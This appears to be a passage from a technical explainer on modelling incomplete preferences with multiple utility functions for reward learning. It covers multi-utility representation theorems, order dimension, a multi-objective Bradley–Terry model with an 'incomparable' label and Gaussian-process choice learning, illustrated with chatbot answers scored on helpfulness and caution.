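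Drago and colleagues return to numerical utilities to get a reward. For a complete ordering, they jointly choose a utility for each trajectory and a reward for each step, so that the rewards along a trajectory add up as closely as possible to its utility. The utilities must keep the rater's order with some minimum gap between neighbours. Beyond that minimum, the gap sizes depend on what is easy to express as a sum of rewards, not on the rater's judgments. For an incomplete ordering, they do the same with several utilities at once. They also suggest that future work relax dominance by considering only some of the compatible utilities.

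Comparing policies on fewer utilities would rank more of them, but leaving utilities out needs a justification. Suppose one chatbot flips a coin to choose between answers A and B, and another always sends C. The coin flip averages 5 for helpfulness and 5 for caution, while C scores 4 on both, so a rater who cares only about those two averages would prefer the coin flip. The graph leaves the two chatbots unranked because it also allows utilities that put C far above both A and B. A rater who thinks that sending a dangerous answer half the time is much worse than always sending a mediocre one would want to keep those utilities.

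## Representing an incomplete ordering with several utility functions

A set of utility functions can record the same incomplete ordering as a graph and may also score answers that nobody has compared. The rule is that x is at least as good as y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set.

Economists call a set of utility functions that together represent an incomplete ordering a multi-utility representation. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit the mathematician Vladimir Levin with introducing the idea in the 1980s. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave results for orderings that are not too incomplete. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that such representations exist under surprisingly weak conditions, except when the set of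 functions has to be finite.

### Why such a set always exists

Every reflexive and transitive ordering has a multi-utility representation, and the proof is short. For each outcome z, define a function u_z by

u_z(x) = 1 if x is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that x is at least as good as y. If u_z(y) = 1, then y is at least as good as z, so by transitivity x is too, and u_z(x) = 1. If u_z(y) = 0, then u_z(x) cannot be lower. So u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z.

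Now suppose that x is not at least as good as y. The function u_y gives y a score of 1, because every outcome is at least as good as itself, and gives x a score of 0. So at least one function scores x below y, as the rule requires.

For the four sleeping-pill answers and A′, the rewording of A, the proof produces these scores (A and A′ share a function because they are equal):

| Answer | u_A | u_B | u_C | u_D |
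|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two outcomes are equal if they have the same score on every function, as A and A′ do. One is better than the other if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, as C does against D. They are incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some function, as A and C do, with A higher on u_A and C higher on u_C.

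Helpfulness and caution represent the same ordering with only two functions.

### The version for gambles

The choice of functions matters much more for gambles, which is what a chatbot produces when it samples its answers. Suppose an engineer replaces the helpfulness and caution scores with their square roots. Taking square roots never changes which of two scores is higher, so both pairs of functions order the definite answers identically. They do not order gambles identically:

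| Option | Average helpfulness, caution | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Always send C | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Flip a coin between A and B | 5, 5 | 1.58, 1.58 |

The coin flip is better under the original scores, but C is better under their square roots, so someone has to ask the rater about gambles.

Dubra and colleagues worked out what those further judgements must look like. Besides reflexivity and transitivity, their theorem has two axioms:

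- Independence: if gamble p is at least as good as gamble q, this remains true after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. If C is at least as good as D, then an even chance of C or A is at least as good as an even chance of D or A.
- Continuity: if each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

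The outcomes must form what mathematicians call a compact metric space, which any finite list does. The theorem states that preferences over gambles satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u under the probabilities in p.

For a finite list of outcomes, the reason is geometric. Write each gamble as a list of probabilities. Independence implies that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q. The favourable differences form a cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another favourable difference. Continuity ensures that the cone contains its own boundary. A standard theorem then describes any such cone as the overlap of a collection of half-spaces,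 each of the form

Σ uᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

The numbers uᵢ are utilities for the outcomes, so each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the preferences are complete and the person is not indifferent among all the outcomes, the cone is a half-space and one function is enough. If the preferences are incomplete, the cone is narrower and representing them takes several functions.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. By the uniqueness theorem, two sets do so exactly when they generate the same larger set by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions together and taking limits. An engineer could multiply every caution score by 1,000, or include "helpfulness plus caution" as a third function, without changing any comparison between gambles, but replacing the scores with their square roots could change some comparisons.

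An engineer can rescale each utility function separately, so the ranking from adding the two functions depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Orderings that no set of utilities can represent

Continuity excludes some preferences that a safety engineer might want. Suppose a second rater compares gambles by average caution and uses average helpfulness only to break ties. Let N be a blank reply that scores 0 on both criteria. For any α above zero, a gamble that sends B with probability α and N otherwise has an average caution of 10α, so the second rater prefers it to A, which has none. But when α is zero, the gamble always sends N, and the rater prefers A because it is more helpful.

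No set of expected utilities can reproduce this. Every function in the set would have to satisfy

αu(B) + (1 − α)u(N) ≥ u(A)

for every positive α. Letting α shrink to zero gives u(N) ≥ u(A) for every function, which would make the blank reply at least as good as A. Adding more functions does not help, since the same argument applies to each of them. Nor is incompleteness to blame, because the second rater can rank any two gambles. An engineer who wants such a priority has to store it separately, for example as an instruction to consult one utility before the other.

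The second rater violates mixture continuity, which requires that if every mixture of x and y containing some x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) found that mixture continuity and independence together guarantee that a set of utilities can represent the ordering when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions. They also found that every space with uncountably many dimensions contains a counterexample.

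Dubra and colleagues left open whether their result holds for gambles over arbitrary outcomes if each gamble has only finitely many possible results. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, showed that, with a suitable form of continuity, it holds if the outcomes are countable (a numbered list could include them all) and fails otherwise. Chatbot answers are countable because they are finite strings of symbols. The possible paths of a robot arm through continuous space are uncountable, so an engineer would need the stronger continuity axiom that Dubra and colleagues use, which treats gambles over nearby paths as close to each other.

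Even without gambles, a relation must be transitive to have a multi-utility representation, as Bosi and colleagues point out. If every function scores x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every function scores x at least as high as z. Luce's cups of coffee break this condition if "I can't taste the difference" counts as "equally good", because the drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but can easily tell one cube of sugar from five.

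One way around this is to record "can't taste the difference" as incomparable. Two noticeable improvements in a row add up to a noticeable improvement, so "noticeably better" is transitive and a set of utility functions can represent it. But this treats two cups that differ by a hundredth of a cube the same as A and B, which differ a great deal.

Bosi and colleagues keep the drinker's relation as it is and let each function score only some of the outcomes. Then x is at least as good as y if some function scores both and every function that scores both gives x at least as high a score. Suppose the outcomes are whole numbers, higher numbers are better, and a difference of 1 is too small to notice. Three functions are enough to represent this relation. The first ties 0 with 1, 3 with 4, and so on, and leaves out 2, 5 and 8. The second ties 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and the third ties 2 with 3 and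 5 with 6. Every pair of neighbours is tied on the one function that scores both, while numbers further apart are still ranked.

### How many utilities an ordering needs

The proof with zeros and ones uses a separate function for every outcome, except that equal outcomes share one. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a workshop version of Drago, Mussi and Metelli's paper on preferences over trajectories, shows that the smallest possible number of functions is the order dimension. A linear extension is a complete ranking that keeps all the rater's strict rankings, and the order dimension is the smallest number of linear extensions whose shared rankings are exactly the rater's own.

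For the original four answers, the dimension is 2. Ranking them by helpfulness gives A, C, D, B, and ranking them by caution gives B, C, D, A. C and D are the only pair in the same order in both lists, with C above D, and they are the only pair the rater ranked. A single list would not be enough because it would rank all six pairs.

The dimension is never larger than the width, which is the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable outcomes. Both equal 1 for a complete ordering. Here the width is 3, because A, B and C are mutually incomparable and no group of four is. The dimension can be much smaller than the width. If a chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, each slightly more helpful and slightly less cautious than the last, the answers are all mutually incomparable, so the width is 1,000, but the dimension is still 2 because helpfulness and caution together represent the ordering.

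Some orderings need many utility functions. Suppose there are three possible warnings, about alcohol, driving and rebound insomnia, and a rater prefers one draft to another only if it contains all the other's warnings and at least one more. The chatbot writes six drafts, three that each contain a different warning and three that each leave out a different warning. The alcohol-only draft is incomparable to the draft that leaves out only alcohol, so at least one function must rank the alcohol-only draft higher. The same applies to the matching pairs of drafts for driving and insomnia.

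No single ranking can put both alcohol-only above everything-but-alcohol and driving-only above everything-but-driving. The first would put alcohol-only above driving-only, because everything-but-alcohol includes the driving warning and so ranks above driving-only. The second would likewise put driving-only above alcohol-only, which is a contradiction. The same holds for any two warnings, so the six drafts need three utilities, one for each warning. By the same argument, twenty drafts with ten warnings need ten utilities.

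Finding the smallest number of functions is hard in general. Checking whether the dimension is at most k is NP-hard for every k from 3 upwards, so no known efficient algorithm works in all cases. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a number within a factor of n^0.99 of the minimum for every ordering of n outcomes. For large n, this rules out any guarantee much better than the one-function-per-outcome construction.

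### Building utilities from a graph

Drago and colleagues avoid the search for the minimum by accepting as many utilities as the width. Their method starts from the graph of the ordering and has four steps:

1. Find the smallest number of paths that together cover every outcome. Outcomes on the same path are all comparable, and the number of paths equals the width.
2. For each path, build a complete ranking that keeps the rater's rankings and puts every outcome on that path above everything incomparable to it.
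3. Turn each ranking into a utility function by giving higher numbers to higher places.
4. Give each outcome its list of scores, one from each function.

For the four chatbot answers, the smallest cover has three paths: A alone, B alone, and C followed by D. The rankings might be A, B, C, D for the first path, B, A, C, D for the second and C, D, A, B for the third. Scoring first place as 4 and last place as 1 gives

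| Answer | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |

C scores higher than D in every column, while the order of each of the other five pairs differs between columns. This method always works because, if two outcomes are incomparable, each lies on some path whose ranking puts it above the other.

The running time is roughly proportional to n(n + w²) for n outcomes and width w. With 1,000 outcomes and a width of 5, that is about a million basic steps. However, the method can use far more functions than necessary. It uses three for the four chatbot answers and would use 1,000 for the 1,000 answers that trade helpfulness for caution.

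Another option is to keep every utility function that respects the ordering. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) studies this largest possible set. For a finite list of outcomes, the set is described by a few linear inequalities, such as u(C) ≥ u(D), and an equation for each tie. A linear-programming solver can search the set for a function with u(x) below u(y). If none exists, x is at least as good as y. The inequalities express the same comparisons as the graph's arrows, so this version needs no more judgements from the rater than the graph does.

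Some researchers replace each score with a set. The draft *Beyond Scalars* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu, 2025) gives each outcome an interval on every criterion and combines the intervals into a geometric shape called a zonotope. One outcome is at least as good as another if its lowest value on each criterion is no lower than the other's highest. This suits a rater who is unsure of the scores. But taken literally, the rule implies that an outcome whose interval has any length is not at least as good as itself, so it works for "better" but cannot record that A and A′ are equal unless their scores are exact. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (Munari, 2020) instead gives each financial position the set of remedies that would make it acceptable. One position is at least as good as another if every remedy that works for the second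 also works for the first. The paper then represents this ordering with ordinary utility functions.

### The same ordering can give different choices from a menu

A graph and a multi-utility representation of it encode the same relation between every pair of outcomes, but they can lead to different choices among three or more outcomes.

Let F be a new draft that scores 5.5 on both helpfulness and caution. It is incomparable to A, which scores 10 and 0, and to B, which scores 0 and 10. A system that keeps every answer no other answer beats will keep all three. A system that keeps only answers that come first on at least one utility may keep fewer, depending on which utilities it has. If its utilities are helpfulness and caution, it keeps A, which comes first on helpfulness, and B, which comes first on caution, but drops F.

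Now add every mixture of the two functions,

u_w = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × caution, with w between 0 and 1.

The ordering stays the same, because an answer that scores at least as high on both criteria scores at least as high on every mixture. But F now comes first when w is between 0.45 and 0.55. At w = 0.5, it scores 5.5 while A and B each score 5.

| Utilities | Comes first on at least one, from A, B and F | From A, B and C |
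|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and caution | A, B | A, B |
| All their mixtures | A, B, F | A, B |
| All mixtures of their square roots | A, B, F | A, B, C |

Every row represents the same ordering of definite answers. C, which scores 4 on both criteria, never comes first on a mixture of the original scores, because A or B always gets at least 5. But C comes first on an even mixture of the square roots of those scores, and on the third path-cover function.

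On the original scores, neither A nor B beats C, but a coin flip between them does, which is why C doesn't come first on any function. Evren proves, for a certain class of preferences over gambles, that the unbeaten options are exactly those that come first on some function if the menu includes every gamble over its members and the set of functions includes all their mixtures. A chatbot that may pick answers at random has such a menu, and can reasonably drop C if the rater accepts the original scores as a guide to gambles. If the square roots better describe the rater's preferences over gambles, dropping C would be a mistake. An engineer who knows only how the rater orders definite answers cannot tell which case applies.

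A system that maximised only helpfulness could also mishandle ties. It might send A instead of the better A⁺, the version of A with one line of warning, because both score 10 on helpfulness. Evren therefore looks for a set of functions for which no option is better than the top option on any one of them. This requires a different rule: p is better than q only if every function gives p a strictly higher average, and the two are equal only if every function gives them the same average. Evren compares the functions in such a set to different selves of one person, any of whom might make the choice. The functions of Dubra and colleagues are more like members of a coalition, which prefers one option to another if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off.

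Under the stricter rule, with helpfulness and caution as the two functions, A⁺ would no longer count as better than A, because they tie on helpfulness. An engineer could restrict the weight w to values from 0.01 to 0.99, so that caution always counts and A⁺ wins again. But this would also rank an answer scoring 10 for helpfulness and 4.9 for caution above one scoring 0 and 5, although the rater has never agreed to give up any caution for any amount of helpfulness. The 0.1-point difference in caution may be too small to matter for a chatbot, but it could matter if it stood for a fatal drug interaction.

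### New answers, storage and gaps in the data

Utilities are most useful when an answer's content determines its scores. Suppose the chatbot writes a draft G that scores 6 for helpfulness and 3 for caution. Those scores are enough to show that G is better than D and incomparable to the other earlier answers, A, A⁺, B, C, E and F. The path-cover utilities' scores are only positions in a list of four answers, so placing G with them would require new judgements from the rater, as it would with a graph.

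The scores can also misplace a new answer without any sign of the error. A draft that matches E on both criteria but gets a dose slightly wrong would tie with E if neither criterion covers accuracy. Adding accuracy as a third function would fix this. Adding functions can turn a tie into a ranking, or either of them into incomparability, but it can never turn incomparability into a ranking. If an engineer is unsure whether a criterion matters, including it therefore risks leaving too many pairs unranked, while omitting it risks ranking pairs the rater wouldn't.

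For a fixed list, storage is seldom a reason to choose one format over the other. With a width of 5, the path-cover method produces five numbers per outcome, and the graph needs at most five arrows per outcome. Comparing two outcomes takes at most five comparisons of numbers, while a program using the graph may have to follow a long chain of arrows. If a trained model computes the scores from the text, the answers don't need to be stored, so storage doesn't depend on how many answers are possible.

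Averages also make two chatbots easier to compare. With a fixed set of utilities, an engineer can use samples to estimate each chatbot's average score under each utility, whereas the graph requires a much harder test over all compatible utilities. But the averages depend on the gaps between scores, and the square-root example showed that judgements about definite answers don't reveal those gaps.

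The graph can leave a pair blank if nobody has asked the rater about it, but a set of utilities gives a result for every pair, because any two lists of scores compare as better, worse, equal or incomparable. If an engineer fits utilities and discards the original labels, nobody can later tell which incomparable pairs came from the rater and which from the fit.

### What the separate utilities may mean

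Each function in a set may represent a criterion, as in the chatbot example or Leonetti's example of a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The functions may also represent different people's preferences, in which case x is at least as good as y when nobody considers it worse, which economists call Pareto dominance. Or they may represent tastes that one person might have in the future. The path-cover functions represent none of these. The third one ranks C and D above A and B only because they share a path, and nobody has to hold that view.

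The interpretation of the functions affects what an engineer may do with them. If each function stands for a person, deleting one means ignoring that person, and "incomparable" means that people disagree, though each may have a complete ranking. If the functions stand for one person's possible future tastes, waiting might resolve the incomparability. If they come from a path cover, nothing justifies giving one of them a weight of, say, 40%.

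We cannot tell from the ordering alone which interpretation is right. Preferences over gambles provide more information, because the uniqueness theorem allows few changes to the representation. Once the units are fixed, Evren's version has a unique smallest closed set of utility functions. But those functions need not be the criteria a person has in mind.

Suppose a third rater also cares about helpfulness and caution, and accepts that a point of caution is worth at least half a point of helpfulness and at most two. The smallest set for this rater, apart from units, is

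u₁ = 2 × helpfulness + caution

u₂ = helpfulness + 2 × caution.

| Answer | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 12 |
| D | 9 | 9 |

Now A and B both beat D, while A, B and C remain incomparable. The third rater ranks three of the six pairs, the original rater ranks one, and someone who adds the two criteria ranks five and ties the sixth. Narrowing the range of acceptable exchange rates lets more pairs be ranked, and a single rate gives an ordinary utility function. The functions u₁ and u₂ each represent a limit on how far the third rater will trade helpfulness against caution, so an engineer who labelled them "helpfulness" and "caution" would misdescribe what the rater values, even though every comparison would be correct.

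## Learning several utilities from comparisons that allow "incomparable"

The rater of the sleeping-pill answers scored each one on helpfulness and caution, so both utilities were known. More often, an engineer has only a list of comparisons and must infer the utilities from them. Drago and colleagues' multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, published in July 2026 and revised in October, does this when people can answer "incomparable". It assigns a probability to each of the four answers (better, worse, equal and incomparable), and training adjusts the utilities until those probabilities fit the answers people gave.

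### Four requirements and four scores

Suppose there are d utilities, and let δ₁, …, δ_d be x's lead over y on each of them. For A against C, the leads are 6 on helpfulness and −4 on caution. Drago and colleagues require any sensible model to behave as follows in extreme cases:

- If x leads by the same amount on every utility and that amount grows without limit, "better" becomes the most likely answer.
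- If x trails in the same way, "worse" does.
- As all the differences shrink to zero, "equal" does.
- If the differences all have the same size but some favour x and others favour y, "incomparable" becomes the most likely answer as that size grows.

Their model meets these requirements by giving each answer a score. With m as the average of the leads, the scores are

better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

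equal: α

incomparable: γ √[(δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²] + β.

The square root measures how unevenly the lead is spread over the utilities. With two utilities it is |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The parameter α sets how readily the person calls things equal, β how readily they say "incomparable" when there is no conflict, and γ how strongly they react to conflict. A softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

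If α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, A's total lead of 2 over C gives "better" a score of 1 and "worse" a score of −1. "Equal" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 0.5 × 10/√2, or about 3.54. The exponentials are 2.72, 0.37, 1.65 and 34.3, which add up to about 39, so the chance of "incomparable" is 34.3/39, or 88%. C's total lead over D is also 2, but it is perfectly even, so "incomparable" scores 0. The exponentials are then 2.72, 0.37, 1.65 and 1, and "better" has a 47% chance.

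| Pair | Leads | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6, −4 | 7% | 1% | 4% | 88% |
| C and D | 1, 1 | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A and A′ | 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| A and B | 10, −10 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| A⁺ and B | 10, −9 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

The last three rows show results that a tie model could not produce. A′, a rewording of A, is most likely to come out equal to A, while B comes out incomparable to A. B is also incomparable to A⁺, which adds a line of warning to A, as the small-improvement test requires.

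The chance of "better" for C over D is only 47%, even though the rater is certain about that pair, because the utilities are small. As in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, larger utilities represent more reliable answers. If every utility were five times as large, "better" would have a 98% chance for C and D, and "incomparable" would be almost certain for A and C. Training on this rater's labels would enlarge the utilities in the same way. With a single utility and no "incomparable" option, the model reduces to Davidson's tie model.

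The formula's weakness is that it measures how much the leads differ in size but ignores whether they differ in sign. Suppose one draft scores 10 for helpfulness and 3 for caution, and another scores 0 and 4. The rater's rule makes them incomparable, but with the settings above, the model gives "better" a 64% chance and "incomparable" only 35%, because the 10-point gain is so much larger than the 1-point loss.

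A larger γ helps with such pairs, but if γ is too large, the model starts to label pairs incomparable even when one outcome is at least as good on every utility. Drago and colleagues therefore consider also requiring that a clear preference be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one outcome dominates the other. With two utilities, any γ between 0 and about 0.71 meets all the requirements. With three, the range narrows to between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value of γ meets them all.

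### Why no such model has a convex loss

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap, so a training algorithm that steadily reduces the loss can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Convexity also means that the average of two explanations of a label never fits the label worse than the worse of the two.

An "incomparable" label makes the loss non-convex. If A and B are labeled "incomparable", two explanations fit equally well. Either A leads by 10 on the first utility and trails by 10 on the second, or the reverse. Under each explanation, the label has a probability of 99.7%, for a loss of about 0.003. Averaging the two leaves no difference on either utility, which gives the label a probability of only 22% and a loss of about 1.54.

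A different formula would not avoid the problem, because Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more utilities, every model that meets the four extreme-case requirements has a non-convex loss for at least one label. They assume that all four losses are convex and reach a contradiction by following a line from one explanation to its opposite, through zero difference in the middle.

1. "Incomparable" has to be the most likely of the four answers at both far ends, so its probability there settles above 1/4 and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability everywhere on the line.
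2. In the middle, "equal" has to be more likely than "incomparable". The probability of "incomparable" is therefore below 1/2, and that of "equal" is above 1/4.
3. At the ends, "equal" has to be less likely than "incomparable". If its probability settled above zero at either end, convexity would only let it rise towards that end, and it would be even lower in the middle, contradicting step 2. So it falls to zero at both ends.
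4. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining probability at the ends. That is more than 1/2, and each must stay below "incomparable", so neither can fall to zero. Their losses level off too, and must be flat.
5. With three probabilities constant, the fourth is constant as well. "Equal" is then zero everywhere, although it had to be the most likely answer in the middle.

### What a local optimum costs

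With a non-convex loss, training may stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Drago and colleagues bound the error for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. At the best solution, the bound on the gap between true and learned answer probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. At a local optimum, the bound has a second term that more data does not reduce, proportional to the share of comparisons that people label "incomparable".

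The second term depends on that share because the other three labels have convex losses. If nobody answered "incomparable", every local optimum would be a global one. But this is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that training on many incomparable pairs will produce a large error.

For two utilities, a program can find the global optimum. An "incomparable" label doesn't show which utility is higher for which member of the pair. Once that is fixed for every such pair, the loss is convex, so the program can solve one convex problem for each consistent way of fixing it and keep the best answer. For a fixed number of features, the number of problems grows polynomially with the number of labels, but it rises steeply as features are added. With 1,000 incomparable pairs, there are at most 2,000 problems for two features and up to about 10⁴⁸ for 25. No efficient procedure is known for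 three utilities.

In this model, only the frequency of "incomparable" answers shows how unevenly a total lead is divided among the utilities. Discarding those labels would restore convexity, but an engineer could then recover only the sum of helpfulness and caution, not each one separately, because the ratios among "better", "worse" and "equal" answers depend only on the total lead.

### What the labels can identify

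Even unlimited data would not fully determine the utilities. The model's predicted labels depend only on the total and the unevenness of the leads, so two different sets of utilities that match on both for every pair give the same predictions.

Drago and colleagues show that with two utilities, only two ambiguities remain, apart from constants added to a utility. The first is that the two utilities may come out swapped, since the labels don't identify which one is "helpfulness". This is harmless. The second is the conflict scale, since halving γ and doubling every utility's distance from the average of the two gives the same predictions. The engineer therefore has to fix γ in advance.

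The choice matters when a system maximises the learned utilities. Suppose the true value is 0.5. For an answer with helpfulness h and caution k, the learned utilities depend on the value the engineer picks:

| γ fixed at | First learned utility | Second learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5h − 0.5k | 1.5k − 0.5h |
| 0.5 | h | k |
| 1 | 0.75h + 0.25k | 0.25h + 0.75k |

If γ is too low, the first learned utility penalises caution. It gives A a score of 15 and A⁺ a score of 14.5, so a chatbot trained to maximise it would leave out the warning the rater wanted. If γ is too high, each learned utility is a blend of helpfulness and caution. A chatbot that maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities will always give helpfulness between 25% and 75% of the weight. It may miss policies that suit more extreme weights, but it won't adopt one that is worse on both criteria. Drago and colleagues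 therefore advise choosing γ at or above its true value.

The blends can also mislead an engineer who uses them to decide which pairs are incomparable. In the third row of the table, the draft scoring 10 and 3 gets 8.25 and 4.75, and the draft scoring 0 and 4 gets 1 and 3. The first draft now scores higher on both utilities, although the rater can't rank the two. The more the engineer overestimates γ, the more incomparable pairs get ranked like this. The predicted probabilities of the four labels don't depend on γ in this way, so they are safer to use for this decision.

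With three or more utilities, the learned utilities can also be rotated through a continuous range of angles. Suppose x leads y by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on both caution and accuracy. A 30-degree rotation can turn this into a lead of 1.73 on one utility, no difference on the second and a deficit of 1.73 on the third. The total is still zero and the unevenness is the same. If the engineer applies the same rotation to every outcome's utilities, no comparison changes, so the engineer can't tell from any amount of data which version is right. This doesn't happen with two utilities because their deviations from the average lie on a line, which can only be flipped, whereas the deviations of three utilities lie in a plane, which can be rotated by any angle.

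The total is always recovered despite the rotations, so a policy that is best for the true total is also best for the learned one. Weights close to even are also safe. With three utilities and γ at or above its true value, a policy that maximises only one learned utility may be worse than another policy on all three true ones, but it can't be worse on all three by more than a quarter of the largest true utility's range. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four kinds of answer can identify only a limited number of utilities satisfactorily.

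These results also hold only if the comparisons are varied enough. With k features, people must judge at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct combinations of feature differences, or 325 for 25 features. A language model may represent a text with 4,096 features, which would require more than eight million combinations. The data must also include the same kind of conflict at two sizes. Otherwise the engineer can't tell people's general readiness to say "incomparable" from their reaction to conflict.

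### The GridWorld illustration

Drago and colleagues tested the model on a simulated agent moving in a five-by-five grid. In the two-utility version, one utility rewards being at a target in the bottom-right corner, and the other rewards being near the top row. Time spent at one place can't be spent at the other, so many trajectories are incomparable. The three-utility version adds two obstacles and a penalty for being next to them.

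In each of ten runs, the researchers collected 2,000 trajectories of 20 steps and sampled 5,000 pairs. A synthetic expert labelled the pairs by drawing answers from the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model itself. The researchers gave the learning algorithm the expert's true value of γ, which removed the conflict-scale ambiguity.

With two utilities, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones. The first gave the target a high reward and the other squares nearly constant rewards, while the second declined from the top row to the bottom. With three, the learned utilities partly mixed with one another, as the theory predicts. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in both of the other utilities, and the "top row" utility also included a reward for the target.

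The two-utility result is mildly encouraging about optimising the non-convex loss, because it came from a standard optimiser with no guarantee of finding even a local optimum. But the expert followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people, whose "incomparable" answers may follow some other rule.

### Learning from the options people keep

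*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) uses a different kind of data. As in Eliaz and Ok's work, a person keeps every option on a menu that no other option there beats, without having to say what beats the rejected ones. The method assumes that no two distinct options are equal, so it treats any two kept options as incomparable, even A and its rewording A′.

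The method starts with one Gaussian process for each hidden utility. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that favours smooth ones. The observed choices then make some functions more plausible and others less so, which gives an estimate of each utility and a margin of error at every point.

The likelihood, which measures how well a set of candidate utilities explains the choices, multiplies two kinds of factor for each menu:

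- For every two kept options, the chance that neither beats the other on all utilities.
- For every rejected option, the chance that at least one kept option beats it on all utilities.

To allow for mistakes, the method replaces "beats it on this utility" with a probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the size of the lead. Suppose the menu is A, C and D, and the rater keeps A and C. With a noise level of 1 point, a 1-point lead counts as a win with probability 84%. A and C each lead clearly on one criterion, so the first factor is almost exactly 1. C leads D by 1 point on both criteria, so it beats D on both with probability 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%. A adds almost nothing to the probability that D is beaten, because it trails D on caution. The likelihood of this choice is therefore about 71%.

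In their 2025 paper on AI safety, Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the approach with options that are points on a line. They made up two utility curves and used them to simulate a person making 100 choices among 60 options. One point had utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, both higher than another point's 7.25 and 1.79, so the simulated person kept only the first. A third point, with 9.1 and 8.88, was lower than the first on one utility but higher on the other, which made the two incomparable, so the person kept both. The method recovered both curves up to increasing transformations, which means it learned the order of the points on each curve but not the sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

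Such transformations include the square roots that changed the comparison of gambles in the previous section, so these utilities don't determine whether to send C or flip a coin between A and B. The order of the options on each utility may not be unique either. For the original four answers, the rankings A, B, C, D and C, D, B, A represent the rater's ordering just as well as helpfulness and caution do. More options and the preference for smooth functions narrow down the possibilities, but a learned utility still isn't guaranteed to match a criterion the person has in mind.

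The 2025 paper also uses a slightly different rule, under which an option is rejected only if, on each utility, some kept option scores at least as high. The two rules agree on pairs but can differ on larger menus, such as A, B and F from the previous section. With helpfulness and caution as the utilities, the 2023 rule keeps F and the 2025 rule rejects it.

An engineer can check whether a person's choices fit the 2023 rule before fitting anything. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives three conditions that together are necessary and sufficient:

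- Chernoff: an option kept from a large menu is also kept from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Expansion: an option kept from each of two menus is also kept when they are combined.
- Aizerman: removing some of the rejected options from a menu does not make any other rejected option acceptable.

The 2025 rule can violate expansion. It keeps F when the menu is A and F and when the menu is B and F, but not when the menu is A, B and F.

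### How many utilities, and how well the method predicts

The number of utilities is usually unknown too. The 2023 paper's method starts with one utility and adds more until predictions of left-out choices stop improving. In a test with 50 menus of three options generated from two utilities, the prediction score (higher is better) was −882 with one utility, −34 with two and −42 with three. One utility scored so low because it can never account for somebody keeping two options. The method also picked the correct number, three, in five datasets built from real measurements.

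One of those datasets describes 3D-printed objects by their printer settings and measures their roughness, strength and elongation. The researchers treated the three measurements as utilities and generated choices between pairs of objects. Their multi-utility method predicted 90% of held-out choices correctly. A Gaussian process with a single utility predicted 74% when coin flips settled the incomparable pairs, and 84% when the majority of the three measurements did. Part of the 16-point gap probably reflects the coin flips, which no model can predict. The majority rule gives a fairer comparison, and under it the multi-utility method was more accurate on four of the five datasets and slightly less accurate on the other.

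Benavoli and colleagues also compared their method with a neural network that Karlson Pfannschmidt and Eyke Hüllermeier designed in 2020 for the same task. The Gaussian processes predicted choices better, mainly because the network often failed to learn utilities consistent with its training data. This is a concern for language models because their reward models are neural networks. The basic Gaussian-process method doesn't scale to language-model datasets either, because for each utility it needs a table with an entry for every pair of options, which means ten billion entries for 100,000 chatbot answers. Approximations exist, but the paper includes no experiments on text near that size.

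### Inferring several utilities without the label

Most researchers who want to learn several utilities don't ask people whether outcomes are incomparable. They get the missing information from an assumption about how people choose, from extra questions, or from disagreement between annotators.

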